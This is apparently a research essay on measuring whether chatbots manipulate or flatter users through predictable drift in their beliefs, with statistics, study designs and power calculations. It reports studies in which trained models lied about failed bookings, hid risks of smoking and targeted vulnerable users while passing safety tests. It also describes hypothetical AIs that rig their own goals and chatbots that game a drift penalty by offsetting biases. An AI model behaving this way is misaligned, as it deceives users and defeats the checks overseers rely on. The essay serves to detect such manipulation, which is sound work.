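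Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. The child still determines their own career when the parents disagree, because it depends on which parent they ask. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can knowingly choose the answer, and the process is riggable.

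They also simulated this choice on a small grid. In one version the parents answered independently and the mother's answer was the correct one, but the father stood closer. An agent with the unriggable process learned to ask the father because it saved time. It expected a reward of 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earned only 2.45. An agent that learned only from what the mother would say earned 5.0.

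Another of their examples shows that an unriggable process can go completely wrong. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win. It will swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

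Careful investigation can be riggable too. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI works out which guard is truthful before asking, and will accept that guard's answer. But if it also works out that the answer will be "cake", and death is easier to provide, it has a reason to leave without asking or to force the guard to say "death".

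Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. But that uninfluenceable process can be contrived. In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, it involves goals such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

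### Do these conditions apply to a chatbot's users?

The danger in these examples is that the AI will steer its own learning, whereas in a conversation the chatbot steers the user's learning.

Unriggability, applied literally to a user, would require their expected final belief to be the same however the chatbot behaves. Nobody who takes a chatbot's replies seriously can meet this requirement, because if two replies would leave a user with different beliefs, always giving one will produce a higher average belief than always giving the other. The condition is realistic only when something restricts what the AI can say, like the law that makes the prosecutor report every finding. The judge is unriggable because her expected belief is 30% under every investigation, and uninfluenceable because she is learning about the defendant's guilt, which the prosecutor can't change. The prosecutor still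 gets twice as many convictions as he would under full disclosure.

Uninfluenceability would at least rule out the random pushes. It would require a user's belief to equal the probability of the claim given the chatbot's replies and how it actually chooses them. The brokerage's customers fail this condition, since a reply that depends on a coin toss should have left them at 50%. But the drift test was attractive because it needed less information. To check uninfluenceability, a researcher must also know either how the chatbot chooses its replies or enough right answers to see whether users who are 90% confident are right 90% of the time.

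Armstrong and colleagues also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to pursue whatever goal someone writes down an hour from now has a reason to write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that person would have written if the AI had never been switched on, it gains nothing by interfering. An equivalent test for a chatbot would compare a user's final belief with what they would have believed without it. That would measure the chatbot's influence, but people consult chatbots to reach conclusions they wouldn't have reached alone, so a difference could be good or bad.

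### Influence on something else

A reader of the post on manipulating learning objected that even uninfluenceable learning allows manipulation. Suppose an AI is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile. Its actions can't affect what it learns about its goal, because it has nothing left to learn. But it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

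A test that tracks users' beliefs about a few claims can also miss manipulation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help choosing between two jobs, and a researcher records how likely the user thinks each job is to pay well. The chatbot might give accurate information about pay but never mention the hours. It might make the user care more about money or feel afraid of turning down an offer. It might also earn the user's trust with weeks of honest answers, then exploit that trust once, on a question outside the study. The recorded beliefs need not drift predictably in any of these cases. The theorem doesn't apply to a change in how much someone values money, because that isn't a probability.

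Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found behaviour of this kind in simulations. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive feedback from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad feedback if told about the error. The model often learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. A researcher could catch this lie by tracking the user's belief about the booking. But sometimes the model tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

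In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues did not measure beliefs, but omissions like these could work by keeping users from thinking about the dangers, without changing how likely they would rate those dangers if asked.

The influence may also reach only a few people. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treated everyone else properly. If a chatbot raised the confidence of 2% of its users by 30 percentage points and left the others alone, the mean drift across all users would be only 0.6 points.

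### Training an AI to minimise drift

He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective for language models, partly to test whether the score measures something useful. It would be evidence that it does if training lowered both the score and the model's forecasting errors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, have since fine-tuned models in a similar way, and this reduced drift in the models' own answers without making them less accurate. Neither study trained a chatbot on its users' beliefs, so we have only arguments and some indirect evidence about what a chatbot would learn from being penalized for drift in those beliefs.

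A chatbot trained with this penalty would ideally learn to inform people honestly. But if it still earned rewards for approval or sales, other strategies would satisfy the penalty too. If the penalty covered only the Martingale Score, which misses uniform shifts, the chatbot could still steer everyone toward the same product. If the penalty also covered mean drift and excess movement, the chatbot could offset one bias with another. For example, it might flatter users about the things they care about and contradict them about trivia just enough to cancel the resulting entrenchment. All three statistics could then be zero in the pooled data. The chatbot could also do most of its persuading before the researcher records the first belief, or be so evasive that nobody changes their mind.

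A chatbot wouldn't have to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever earns a better score. Carroll and colleagues discuss how manipulation can arise similarly when a model is trained on human approval, because the model will learn to use an authoritative tone if that tone leads people to approve wrong answers.

The indirect evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who tried two ways of making their model less harmful. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved its results on safety evaluations but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even though Williams and colleagues had not trained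 them to pass those tests. These results show that a small model can learn to exploit a flawed signal within a few rounds of training, but not that a drift penalty would fail, because the experiments used simulated users and a reward for approval.

### The limits on drift-free influence

Even so, a chatbot that can't shift average beliefs has much less power than one that can. The prosecutor wins only 60% of his cases, whereas he would win them all if the judge believed everything he said. Carlsmith's limit on large rises in confidence also applies here. If people start with confidence p in a claim and act once their confidence reaches a higher level t, at most a fraction p/t of them will act. A chatbot therefore could not give large numbers of people Allan Brooks's delusion unless their beliefs drifted or they had been far too confident in it to begin with.

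Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, when receivers are rational, no other form of communication benefits a persuader more than designing the information they receive. Some persuaders don't benefit even from that. For example, a company that only wants to maximize people's average trust in its product, and values each extra point of trust equally, gains nothing from persuasion that leaves the average unchanged.

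In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), the persuaders probably moved beliefs further than they could have without causing predictable drift. The paper builds on the theory of Bayesian persuasion and scores language models on how far they move another model along a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved a small Llama model an average of 1.27 points toward DeepSeek-R1's chosen side. If the seven positions stand for equal ranges of confidence, the Llama model's average confidence must have drifted, because a persuader that left it unchanged could gain less than one point, and only because the scale rounds confidence to whole points.

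Influencing beliefs without causing drift is also harder. Flattery requires knowing only what the user just said, and arguing for a fixed conclusion doesn't require even that, but both cause drift in naive users. The prosecutor must know how confident the judge has to be to convict, and the judge must know how the prosecutor's investigation works. The brokerage must argue as many customers down to 10% as up to 90%, which suits it only because it profits either way.

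Armstrong and colleagues report a similar benefit of unriggable learning, which they call "a mild positive". An AI with an unriggable learning process will never choose an action that is certain to be worse by every goal it might have just to influence which goal it learns, but an AI with a riggable process may. For example, when the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child would still ask the mother even if doing so lost them an extra point whichever career they ended up in.

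The limit is stricter for claims users find far-fetched than for decisions they are already close to making. If people are 50% confident that they should leave a job and will resign at 60%, a chatbot could in principle get five out of six of them to resign without changing their average confidence.

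## How can honest evidence be told apart from manipulation?

An AI that only tells the truth can still shift people's average beliefs in a direction that an observer could have predicted. This usually happens because people are miscalibrated, so correct answers move their average confidence toward the share of their claims that are true. An AI can also manipulate people without shifting their average beliefs.

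### Users who hear only the truth

Suppose an assistant always gives the right answer and proves it, so that users end with either 0% or 100% confidence in each claim. One group of users is underconfident, giving 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. Their confidence in the first set of claims rises from 60% to an average of 80%, because 80% of those claims are true, and their confidence in the second set falls from 40% to an average of 20%. The Martingale Score is 0.40/0.20 = +2.0 and the excess movement is −0.04. Both values indicate entrenchment, so the effect of honest proof on these users could be mistaken for the effect of sycophancy.

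Another group is overconfident, giving 90% to claims that are true 70% of the time and 10% to claims that are true 30% of the time. After they hear the truth, their average beliefs are 70% and 30%, respectively. Their score is −0.40/0.80 = −0.5, which looks like overreaction.

This negative slope can hide sycophancy. Suppose that in two conversations out of three, the assistant instead tells users that whichever side they favour is certainly right, and the users believe it. If users start at 90% and the remaining third finish at 70%, the average final belief is 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 70% = 90%. The Martingale Score, mean drift and excess movement are all zero. But the favoured side is wrong in 30% of cases, and the assistant confirms it in two thirds of those, so one user in five leaves certain of something false.

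The table gives the Martingale Score for both groups and for a calibrated one, with three assistants that users believe completely.

| Users | Always honest | Flatters in 2 of 3 conversations | Always flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident (60% and 40%) | +2.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Calibrated (70% and 30%) | 0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Overconfident (90% and 10%) | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

An honest assistant with underconfident users scores eight times as high as a completely sycophantic one with overconfident users.

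If users give each claim in a set probability $b$, and a share $c$ of the claims are true, honest and conclusive evidence changes their average belief by $c - b$. Weaker evidence moves it part of the way to $c$. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) describes a theorem by Kartik and colleagues that covers both cases. If an observer and a Bayesian have different priors, the observer expects new information to bring the Bayesian's average belief closer to the observer's own prior, and more accurate information to bring it closer still. Here, $c$ takes the place of the observer's prior.

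The more an honest assistant teaches miscalibrated users, the further its score is from zero. An assistant that dodged every question would leave the overconfident users at 90% and 10% and get a perfect score of zero.

### Who picks the claims

Whether someone is calibrated depends partly on which claims they face. Suppose a person assigns 70% probability to any claim that sounds plausible, and 70% of the plausible claims they meet in daily life are true. A researcher then tests an assistant on 40 plausible claims, 30 of which are common misconceptions. If the assistant honestly and conclusively shows which claims are true, the person's average belief falls from 70% to 25%. The researcher could easily mistake this mean drift of 45 points toward "false" for steering.

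In records of ordinary chatbot use, users choose which claims to ask about, and this biases the test only when their choice reflects something their stated confidence doesn't account for. Suppose an employee is 80% sure of each of many beliefs about tax rules, and 80% of these beliefs are true. The employee asks a chatbot only about the beliefs a colleague has just disputed, half of which are true. If the employee has already lowered their confidence in those beliefs to 50%, an honest chatbot won't change their average confidence. If they still say 80%, an honest chatbot will lower it by 30 points.

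On some subjects, zero drift in people's average belief should itself arouse suspicion. If people who ask a chatbot about their own business ideas give them, on average, a 70% chance of being good, and only 30% are good, then an honest and informative chatbot has to lower many of their estimates. A chatbot that left the average at 70% would pass the test even though they were still overconfident.

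Users can also bias the test by leaving early. Suppose honest replies move users from 50% to either 80% or 20%, equally often, and half of those who get the bad news and drop to 20% leave before giving a second rating. The remaining users average 60%, so the researcher sees a 10-point rise even though the average across all users stayed at 50%.

### Three explanations for any drift

Economists who study decisions in the laboratory have a similar problem. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that an experiment tests a theory of updating jointly with the participants' guesses about how the experiment works. As in Molavi's result, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating if there are no limits on what those guesses could be. An experiment can test updating only if its procedure limits what participants could reasonably suppose, for instance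 by generating the information while they watch.

For a chatbot's users, the drift at a given prior splits into three parts. Let $p_1(s)$ and $p_0(s)$ be the real chances of reply $s$ when the claim is true and when it is false, and let $q_1(s)$ and $q_0(s)$ be the chances the user assumes. Let $P(s)$ be the overall real chance of the reply, $b(s)$ the user's belief after it, and $B(s)$ what Bayes' rule would give on the user's own assumptions. Then the expected change is

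$$\underbrace{\sum_s P(s)\,[b(s) - B(s)]}_{\text{updating}} + \underbrace{(c - b)\sum_s [q_1(s) - q_0(s)]\,B(s)}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \big\{c\,[p_1(s) - q_1(s)] + (1-c)\,[p_0(s) - q_0(s)]\big\}\,B(s)}_{\text{the user's model of the AI}}$$

The first part is zero if the user follows Bayes' rule, the second if the user's priors are calibrated, and the third if the user knows how the AI answers. A test for drift is therefore a joint test of all three conditions. If the sum isn't zero, at least one part isn't, but the test can't identify which one. The parts can also cancel to give a sum of zero, as they did for the overconfident users with the flattering assistant.

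Sycophancy and steering usually enter through the third part, but so does unjustified suspicion of an honest AI. Evidence suggests that people's picture of an AI is often wrong. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. Participants revised their estimates of its accuracy at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires. They also carried their estimates over between tasks. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next one 3 to 4 points higher, so someone who has seen a chatbot correct grammar well may trust it too much on an unrelated subject, such as their marriage.

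He and colleagues present the Martingale Score as a measure that needs no right answers. It can be calculated without knowing whether any particular claim is correct, but treating a nonzero score as a fault requires assuming that $c = b$ at every level of confidence, meaning that the priors already match how often the claims are true.

### Comparing assistants

A researcher can avoid estimating the first two parts by randomly assigning users to assistants. The groups will then be equally miscalibrated and equally stubborn on average, so a difference between their slopes must come from the assistants. A good set of three would be the ordinary assistant, an impartial one, and one instructed to be sycophantic. The third shows how sycophancy affects the score among these users.

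Consider the overconfident users in the table, and suppose the ordinary assistant is the one that flatters in two conversations out of three. Its score of zero looks innocent. But the impartial assistant scores −0.5 and the sycophantic one +0.25, so the ordinary assistant sits

$$\frac{0 - (-0.5)}{0.25 - (-0.5)} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of the way from impartial to sycophantic, which is exactly how often it flatters. The same calculation gives two thirds in the other two rows.

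Comparing people who already use different assistants would be a much weaker test, even after matching them on their stated priors, because two people who both say 70% may respond differently to the same reply. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares and picked one square at random, so the share of white squares was the correct prior for that square being white. A computer test then reported the square's colour, and participants knew that the test was right 60% of the time or, in another group, 80%. This controlled both the prior and what participants believed about the source's reliability, leaving only updating. When participants had up to 30 seconds to study the grid, they were more confident in their priors, and changed their minds less, than when they saw it for a quarter of a second.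 This difference in confidence should not have affected a Bayesian's average belief.

Users may also want different things from a chatbot. Beaumaster and Schrater imagine two users who each tell a chatbot that they think their neighbour is watching them. They type the same words, but one wants to examine the evidence and the other wants confirmation. If one assistant attracts more users of the second kind, its users may become entrenched more often for reasons that have little to do with how it answers. Randomly assigning users to assistants spreads both kinds evenly.

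The comparison assumes that the impartial assistant really is impartial. If a researcher creates it by giving the ordinary assistant new instructions, it may keep some of the same bias, which would make the difference between the two assistants too small. The comparison also assumes that users don't notice the sycophantic assistant is flattering them. If they do, they discount its praise, the gap between the two reference scores shrinks, and the ordinary assistant looks more sycophantic than it is.

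Random assignment also can't rule out differences in how informative the assistants are. The evasive assistant would score zero with overconfident users, half a point above the honest one, so it would appear to flatter them. A researcher therefore has to make the assistants equally informative, or at least check whether each one's users became more accurate.

### Arguing both sides

Another comparison gives half the users an assistant that argues for a claim and the other half one that argues against it. Both groups discuss the same claim, so neither its truth nor a shared error in their priors can explain why their final beliefs differ.

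The earlier chatbot uses true evidence to steer users toward H, and a second one uses true evidence to steer them against it. If H is true and everyone starts 70% confident in H, naive users finish on average at 75.1% with the first chatbot and 67.0% with the second. The gap of about 8 points would be the same if H were false. Informed users, who know how each chatbot selects its evidence, finish less than one point apart.

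A wide gap suggests that users fail to allow for one-sided selection of evidence, assuming they could have known about it. The gap measures how easily a one-sided assistant can change people's beliefs, not whether the assistant they normally use is one-sided. Because the researcher fixes the side in advance, this design also can't detect sycophancy, where the side the assistant takes depends on the user.

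### Telling users about the AI

If users' beliefs drift because they misunderstand the AI, correcting the misunderstanding should reduce the drift. Researchers can test this by disclosing the AI's instructions to a random half of the users.

In the overconfident group, suppose users learn that the assistant flatters in two conversations out of three. Confirmation now raises a user at 90% to only 93%, while contradiction still lowers them to zero. Nine in ten of the users at 90% hear confirmation, so their average falls to 84%, and the Martingale Score falls from 0 to −0.16. This change shows that the original score of 0 masked the flattery. With an honest assistant, disclosure would have left the score at −0.5, because knowing that the assistant is honest doesn't correct anyone's priors.

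Disclosure works only if users read it, believe it and can apply it. Some may overreact and distrust good evidence. If beliefs still drift after disclosure, the cause might be miscalibration, poor updating, or a form of persuasion that people can't resist even when they expect it. Sycophancy often comes from training, so there may be no instructions to disclose. In that case, the researcher can disclose the assistant's record, such as how often it agreed with earlier users.

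### Checks on the users' beliefs

Asking users beforehand which way they expect their beliefs to move tests whether they could predict the drift. Agranov and Detkova found that people can answer a similar question about someone else. Participants who shared another person's prior expected new evidence to leave that person's average belief unchanged. Those with a different prior expected the person's average belief to move toward their own, though they did not adjust enough for how accurate the evidence was.

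People seem worse at foreseeing their own biases, however, so a user who forecasts no change and then drifts may have misjudged themselves rather than the AI. Asking users how often they expect the assistant to agree with them doesn't fully solve this either. The overconfident users at 90% would expect agreement nine times out of ten, which is exactly how often they get it from the assistant that flatters in two conversations out of three.

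A more direct check is to include some claims with known answers. The researcher can then see, for example, that users who say 90% are right only 70% of the time. By Kartik and colleagues' theorem, honest evidence that these users understand correctly would move their average belief to between 90% and 70%, depending on the strength of the evidence. If claims that users put at 10% are likewise true 30% of the time, the group's Martingale Score should be between −0.5 and 0. A score above zero would need another explanation. Checking for a positive score would catch only an assistant that flatters more than two thirds of the time, but the researcher can also use the known answers to count how many users finished certain and wrong.

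Results from questions with known answers apply to other questions only to the extent that users and the assistant treat the two kinds alike. People who are well calibrated about geography may be badly calibrated about their own marriages, and an assistant might behave better on claims that anyone can check.

Wording claims in both directions separates a tendency to say "true" from movement toward one side. In the test with 30 misconceptions, a researcher could negate half the claims, so that a user who gives the original wording 70% gives the negated wording 30%. Honest answers then lower belief by 45 points on the original claims and raise it by 45 on the negated ones, so the mean drift toward "true" falls to zero. But the Martingale Score becomes −0.90/0.40 = −2.25, which makes the bad selection of claims look like overreaction. Balanced wording helps against habits of agreement, in users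 or in the AI, but it can't correct inaccurate priors.

### Messages with nothing to learn

Experimental economists go further by removing the information from the message. If a message gives a Bayesian no information, any systematic response to it must come from something other than information. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) uses this idea to study motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in favour of what one would like to believe.

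In one question, about 1,000 Americans saw the murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and guessed the rate for 2016, at the end of his presidency. Their guess was the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and estimated the chance that it was True News.

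The message contains no clue to its source. The participant gives the answer a 50% chance of being higher, so True News has a 50% chance of sending "higher". Fake News sends "higher" when the answer is lower, which also has a 50% chance. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the participant's trust unchanged, whichever message arrives. The common errors of giving too much or too little weight to priors or to evidence also leave it unchanged.

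On nine political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Ratings for neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On political topics, participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Thaler's explanation is that past motivated reasoning had already skewed people's guesses in the direction they preferred, and Fake News pointed them further that way.

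Thaler considered several other explanations. Some participants may have given their average expectation instead of the midpoint, but the effect was similar when the guess lay exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds. Others may have rated messages to express loyalty to their party. But their first guesses would then already have expressed that loyalty, and participants were still more likely to revise their guesses after messages that suited their party. It remains possible that the second screen made people think harder, which led them toward their party's view, although they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones.

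Thaler says the experiment is a joint test, because it assumes which answers Democrats and Republicans would like to be true. The experiment also supports the doubt about self-forecasts. When Thaler asked some participants what they would pay for a message, they valued political and neutral messages about equally, which suggests that they didn't expect to distort the political ones.

Participants were also more likely to follow a message that moved them further from the average guess than one that moved them closer to it. An honest assistant with motivated users could produce the same pattern.

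The design could also isolate the effect of an AI's manner. An assistant could deliver Thaler's messages in a warm or neutral style, chosen by a coin flip that users know about, so the style would carry no information about the source. If users still trusted the warm messages more, the warmth would be influencing them without giving them evidence. This would hold whether or not their priors were calibrated, since the comparison depends only on how they respond to the two styles. That result would show that users are susceptible to warmth, but not that any assistant in use takes advantage of it.

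### A complete study

A study of whether an assistant selects evidence to please its users could combine most of these designs.

1. The researchers draw 60 claims at random from a large list that someone else compiled for another purpose. Forty have known answers, and 20 don't yet, such as whether a bill will pass next year. The researchers write each claim in both directions and collect a file of 12 pieces of real evidence about it.
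2. Each user discusses six claims. The user picks three and a computer picks three, which will show whether users' own choices change the result. Before each conversation, the user states a probability for the claim and estimates how often the assistant will side with them.
3. The computer assigns each user to one assistant for all six claims, since Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. All the assistants run on the same model and present six items from the file. For the impartial assistant, a program draws the six items at random. The ordinary assistant knows the user's opinion and chooses for itself. The sycophantic one has instructions to choose the items that best support the user.
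4. A random half of each group first reads how its assistant selects evidence. For the ordinary assistant, this includes the share of items that supported the user's view in a pilot study.
5. Users state their probability again afterwards. The researchers pay for this second rating whatever it is, and report how many users in each group dropped out.
6. For each group, the researchers calculate the average change at each level of prior belief, the Martingale Score, and the predicted change for an undecided user. They decide in advance that the main result will be the ordinary assistant's score minus the impartial one's, among users who didn't read the disclosure.

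Suppose the scores are −0.20 for the impartial assistant, −0.05 for the ordinary one and +0.30 for the sycophantic one. The ordinary assistant is then 30% of the way from impartial to sycophantic, provided the differences are larger than noise in the ratings could produce. Its score alone would suggest slight overreaction. If the gap between the ordinary and impartial assistants is smaller among users who read the disclosure, users who didn't read it had probably misjudged how the ordinary assistant chose its evidence.

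An innocent explanation is that the ordinary assistant might have chosen the strongest evidence, which will often support users who are already right. The 40 claims with known answers help to test this. If the ordinary assistant's users finished closer to the truth than the impartial assistant's users, better evidence is the more likely explanation. The selection misled them if they finished further from the truth. For the 20 open claims, the researchers would have to assume that the assistant chose its evidence in the same way.

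The files keep the amount of evidence equal, but they also prevent the assistants from inventing facts, which real assistants can do. A fourth group could talk to the ordinary assistant without a file, but if that group's score differed from the others, it would be harder to tell whether the assistant had flattered its users more or told them more.

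## How much data does the test need, and what does noise do to it?

Someone worried about a friend who talks to a chatbot every night may have only one belief trajectory to examine, made up of the friend's reports after each conversation of how confident they are. Augenblick and Rabin have worked out when a single trajectory is enough to justify suspicion.

### One user

Suppose the friend starts 50% confident in a claim and eventually learns whether it is true. If they are a Bayesian with a calibrated prior, their total movement (the sum of their squared changes in belief) averages 0.25, which equals the uncertainty they started with. Movement is never negative, so few trajectories can be far above the average. If more than 5% of trajectories had movement above 5, those alone would push the average above 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. An observer who sees movement above 5 can therefore reject Bayesian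 updating at the 5% level, meaning that at most 5% of such Bayesians would be wrongly flagged.

Augenblick and Rabin lower the limit to 2.69 by also working out how much movement can vary between trajectories, and their numerical calculations suggest that about 1.31 would be enough. If the friend keeps swinging between 30% and 70%, each swing adds 0.16, so it takes about 31 swings to pass the first limit, 17 to pass 2.69 and 8 to pass 1.31. All three limits allow for the worst possible source of information. With ordinary signals that are right 75% of the time, only 5% of trajectories have movement above about 0.65.

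The limits still apply if the friend never learns the truth. Learning it at the end could only add movement, so a trajectory that had already passed a limit would stay above it.

There is no matching limit for too little movement, so measuring movement can't flag a user who slides steadily into a delusion. Suppose the friend climbs from 50% to 99% in 98 steps of half a percentage point. The total movement is only about 0.0025, and a Bayesian could easily follow the same path. If Bayesians thought each message had a 0.5% to 1% chance of containing a fatal objection, about half of them would encounter none and reach 99%.

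If researchers require worst-case limits, adding trajectories improves the test only slowly. For 20 trajectories that start at 50% and end in certainty, total movement should average 5, and the worst-case upper limit is 16.2. There is a lower limit only after 100 trajectories. For 200, the total should be between 14.6 and 85.4.

Most researchers would instead divide the average excess movement by its standard error and compare the result with a normal curve. This fails when small changes are offset mainly by rare, large ones. The friend's steady climb contains almost a hundred updates with negative excess movement and none of the sudden drops that would have offset them, so the test would indicate entrenchment with high confidence. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. That takes about 130 updates of 15 percentage points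 each, or 120,000 updates of half a point.

This number comes from simulations of more than 300,000 mixtures of Bayesian updates. With a total movement of 3, the false alarm rate was below 10% for 97% of the mixtures. Some cases need more movement. When signals were right 95% of the time, the test gave false alarms 15% of the time with 30 trajectories, even though their total movement would average about 7.5.

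### Many users

With many users, researchers can calculate in advance how many updates they need. Let $s_b$ be the standard deviation of the priors and $s_\varepsilon$ the standard deviation of the part of each update that the prior doesn't predict. The Martingale Score differs from the true slope by

$$M - \beta_1 = \frac{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}$$

If the $n$ updates are independent, the top has a standard deviation of about $s_b s_\varepsilon \sqrt n$ and the bottom is about $n s_b^2$. The standard error is therefore

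$$\text{SE}(M) \approx \frac{s_\varepsilon}{s_b \sqrt n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 for updates and 0.25 for priors. The standard error of the slope is then $0.6/\sqrt n$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true slope has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and if the true slope is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, about 80% of estimates will pass it.

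| Effect to detect | Independent updates needed |
|---|---|
| Slope of 0.05 | 1,130 |
| Slope of 0.10 | 280 |
| Mean drift of 0.02 | 440 |
| Difference of 0.15 between two assistants' slopes | 250 for each assistant |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of updates needed to detect it. The spread of the priors matters just as much. If users are mostly undecided, so that their priors have a standard deviation of only 0.10, detecting a slope of 0.10 takes about 1,770 updates instead of 280.

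### Shared users and shared claims

Updates are rarely independent. A user who resists changing their mind about one claim tends to resist on others, and people who discuss the same claim hear similar evidence. If each cluster contains $m$ updates and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the researcher needs about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many updates to measure mean drift. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the researcher needs about 1,230 updates instead of the 440 in the table.

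Shared claims can reduce the effective sample size even more, because thousands of people may discuss each one. Suppose 10,000 users each discuss one of 20 claims, with 500 users per claim, and updates on the same claim have a correlation of 0.1. Those 10,000 updates provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. Adding users would barely help, since 20 claims can provide the equivalent of at most 20/0.1 = 200 independent updates. Detecting a drift of 0.02 would take at least 45 claims, however many people took part.

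Augenblick and Rabin allowed for both kinds of clustering in their data from geopolitical forecasters. Their published figures imply a standard error at least eight times as large as independent forecasts would have given. The nearly 600,000 forecasts in the data were therefore worth fewer than 10,000 independent ones.

The same problem arises when a language model reasons in several steps. In one check by He and colleagues, a judge took 24,921 belief readings from 3,834 problems, an average of 6.5 per problem. The ordinary t-test treats these readings as independent, so standard errors clustered by problem would be safer.

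### Watching for drift as the data arrive

A company that runs a chatbot would probably want to check for drift every day, but an ordinary test is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Checking the results at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, and someone who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a famous study on "power posing". Its lead author later recalled that the team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, looking at the results along the way.

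Their solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each conversation, bets on how the user's belief will change. If the martingale property holds, every bet is fair. The gambler's wealth $W$ changes according to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,[\,1 + k_t\,(b_{t+1} - b_t)\,]$$

where the stake $k_t$ must be small enough that the wealth can't fall below zero. Statisticians call this wealth a test martingale. At any moment it is also an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, which *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses to check weather forecasts, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) turns this into a rule for stopping. At the 5% level, the company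 can reject the martingale property as soon as the gambler has $20, no matter how often it has looked.

Suppose a sycophantic chatbot's users start at 30% or 70% and move an average of five points further toward their own side, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A gambler who always bets on that side with a stake of 1 will reach $20 after about 80 conversations on average. A one-sided test with a fixed sample would need about 56 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the drift, so being able to check the results at any time adds fairly few conversations here.

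The bets also show why the friend's steady climb is so hard to flag. The largest safe stake on a rise is $1/b_t$, because the belief might fall to zero, and with that stake each rise multiplies the gambler's wealth by $b_{t+1}/b_t$. A climb from 50% to 99% therefore turns $1 into only $1.98, however many steps it takes. A climb from 2% to 90% turns it into $45. This is another form of Carlsmith's limit on large rises in confidence. So a single trajectory can raise an alarm if the claim seemed far-fetched at first and the observer chose in advance which side to bet on.

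Clustering remains a problem, since each bet must be fair given everything the gambler has already seen. If ninety users have heard a chatbot debunk a rumour, the gambler can guess how the next user's belief will move. The company could bet separately on each claim and average the results, because an average of e-values is still an e-value, even when the claims are related. But the bets within each claim would still have to be fair.

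### How noise imitates overreaction

Researchers have to estimate a user's belief from a number that the user typed or that a language model inferred from a transcript, and either can be off. Suppose a user is really 62% confident but types 70%. Their next answer will probably be lower, even if they haven't changed their mind. If they had typed 54% instead, their next answer would probably be higher. Noise therefore makes high readings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which is the same pattern that overreaction produces.

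Mattias Akke and colleagues calculate the size of this bias in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Let each reading equal the true belief plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The error in the prior raises the measured prior and lowers the measured change by the same amount. It therefore subtracts $\sigma^2$ from their covariance and adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the priors:

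$$\text{measured slope} = \frac{\beta_1\,\text{Var}(b) - \sigma^2}{\text{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

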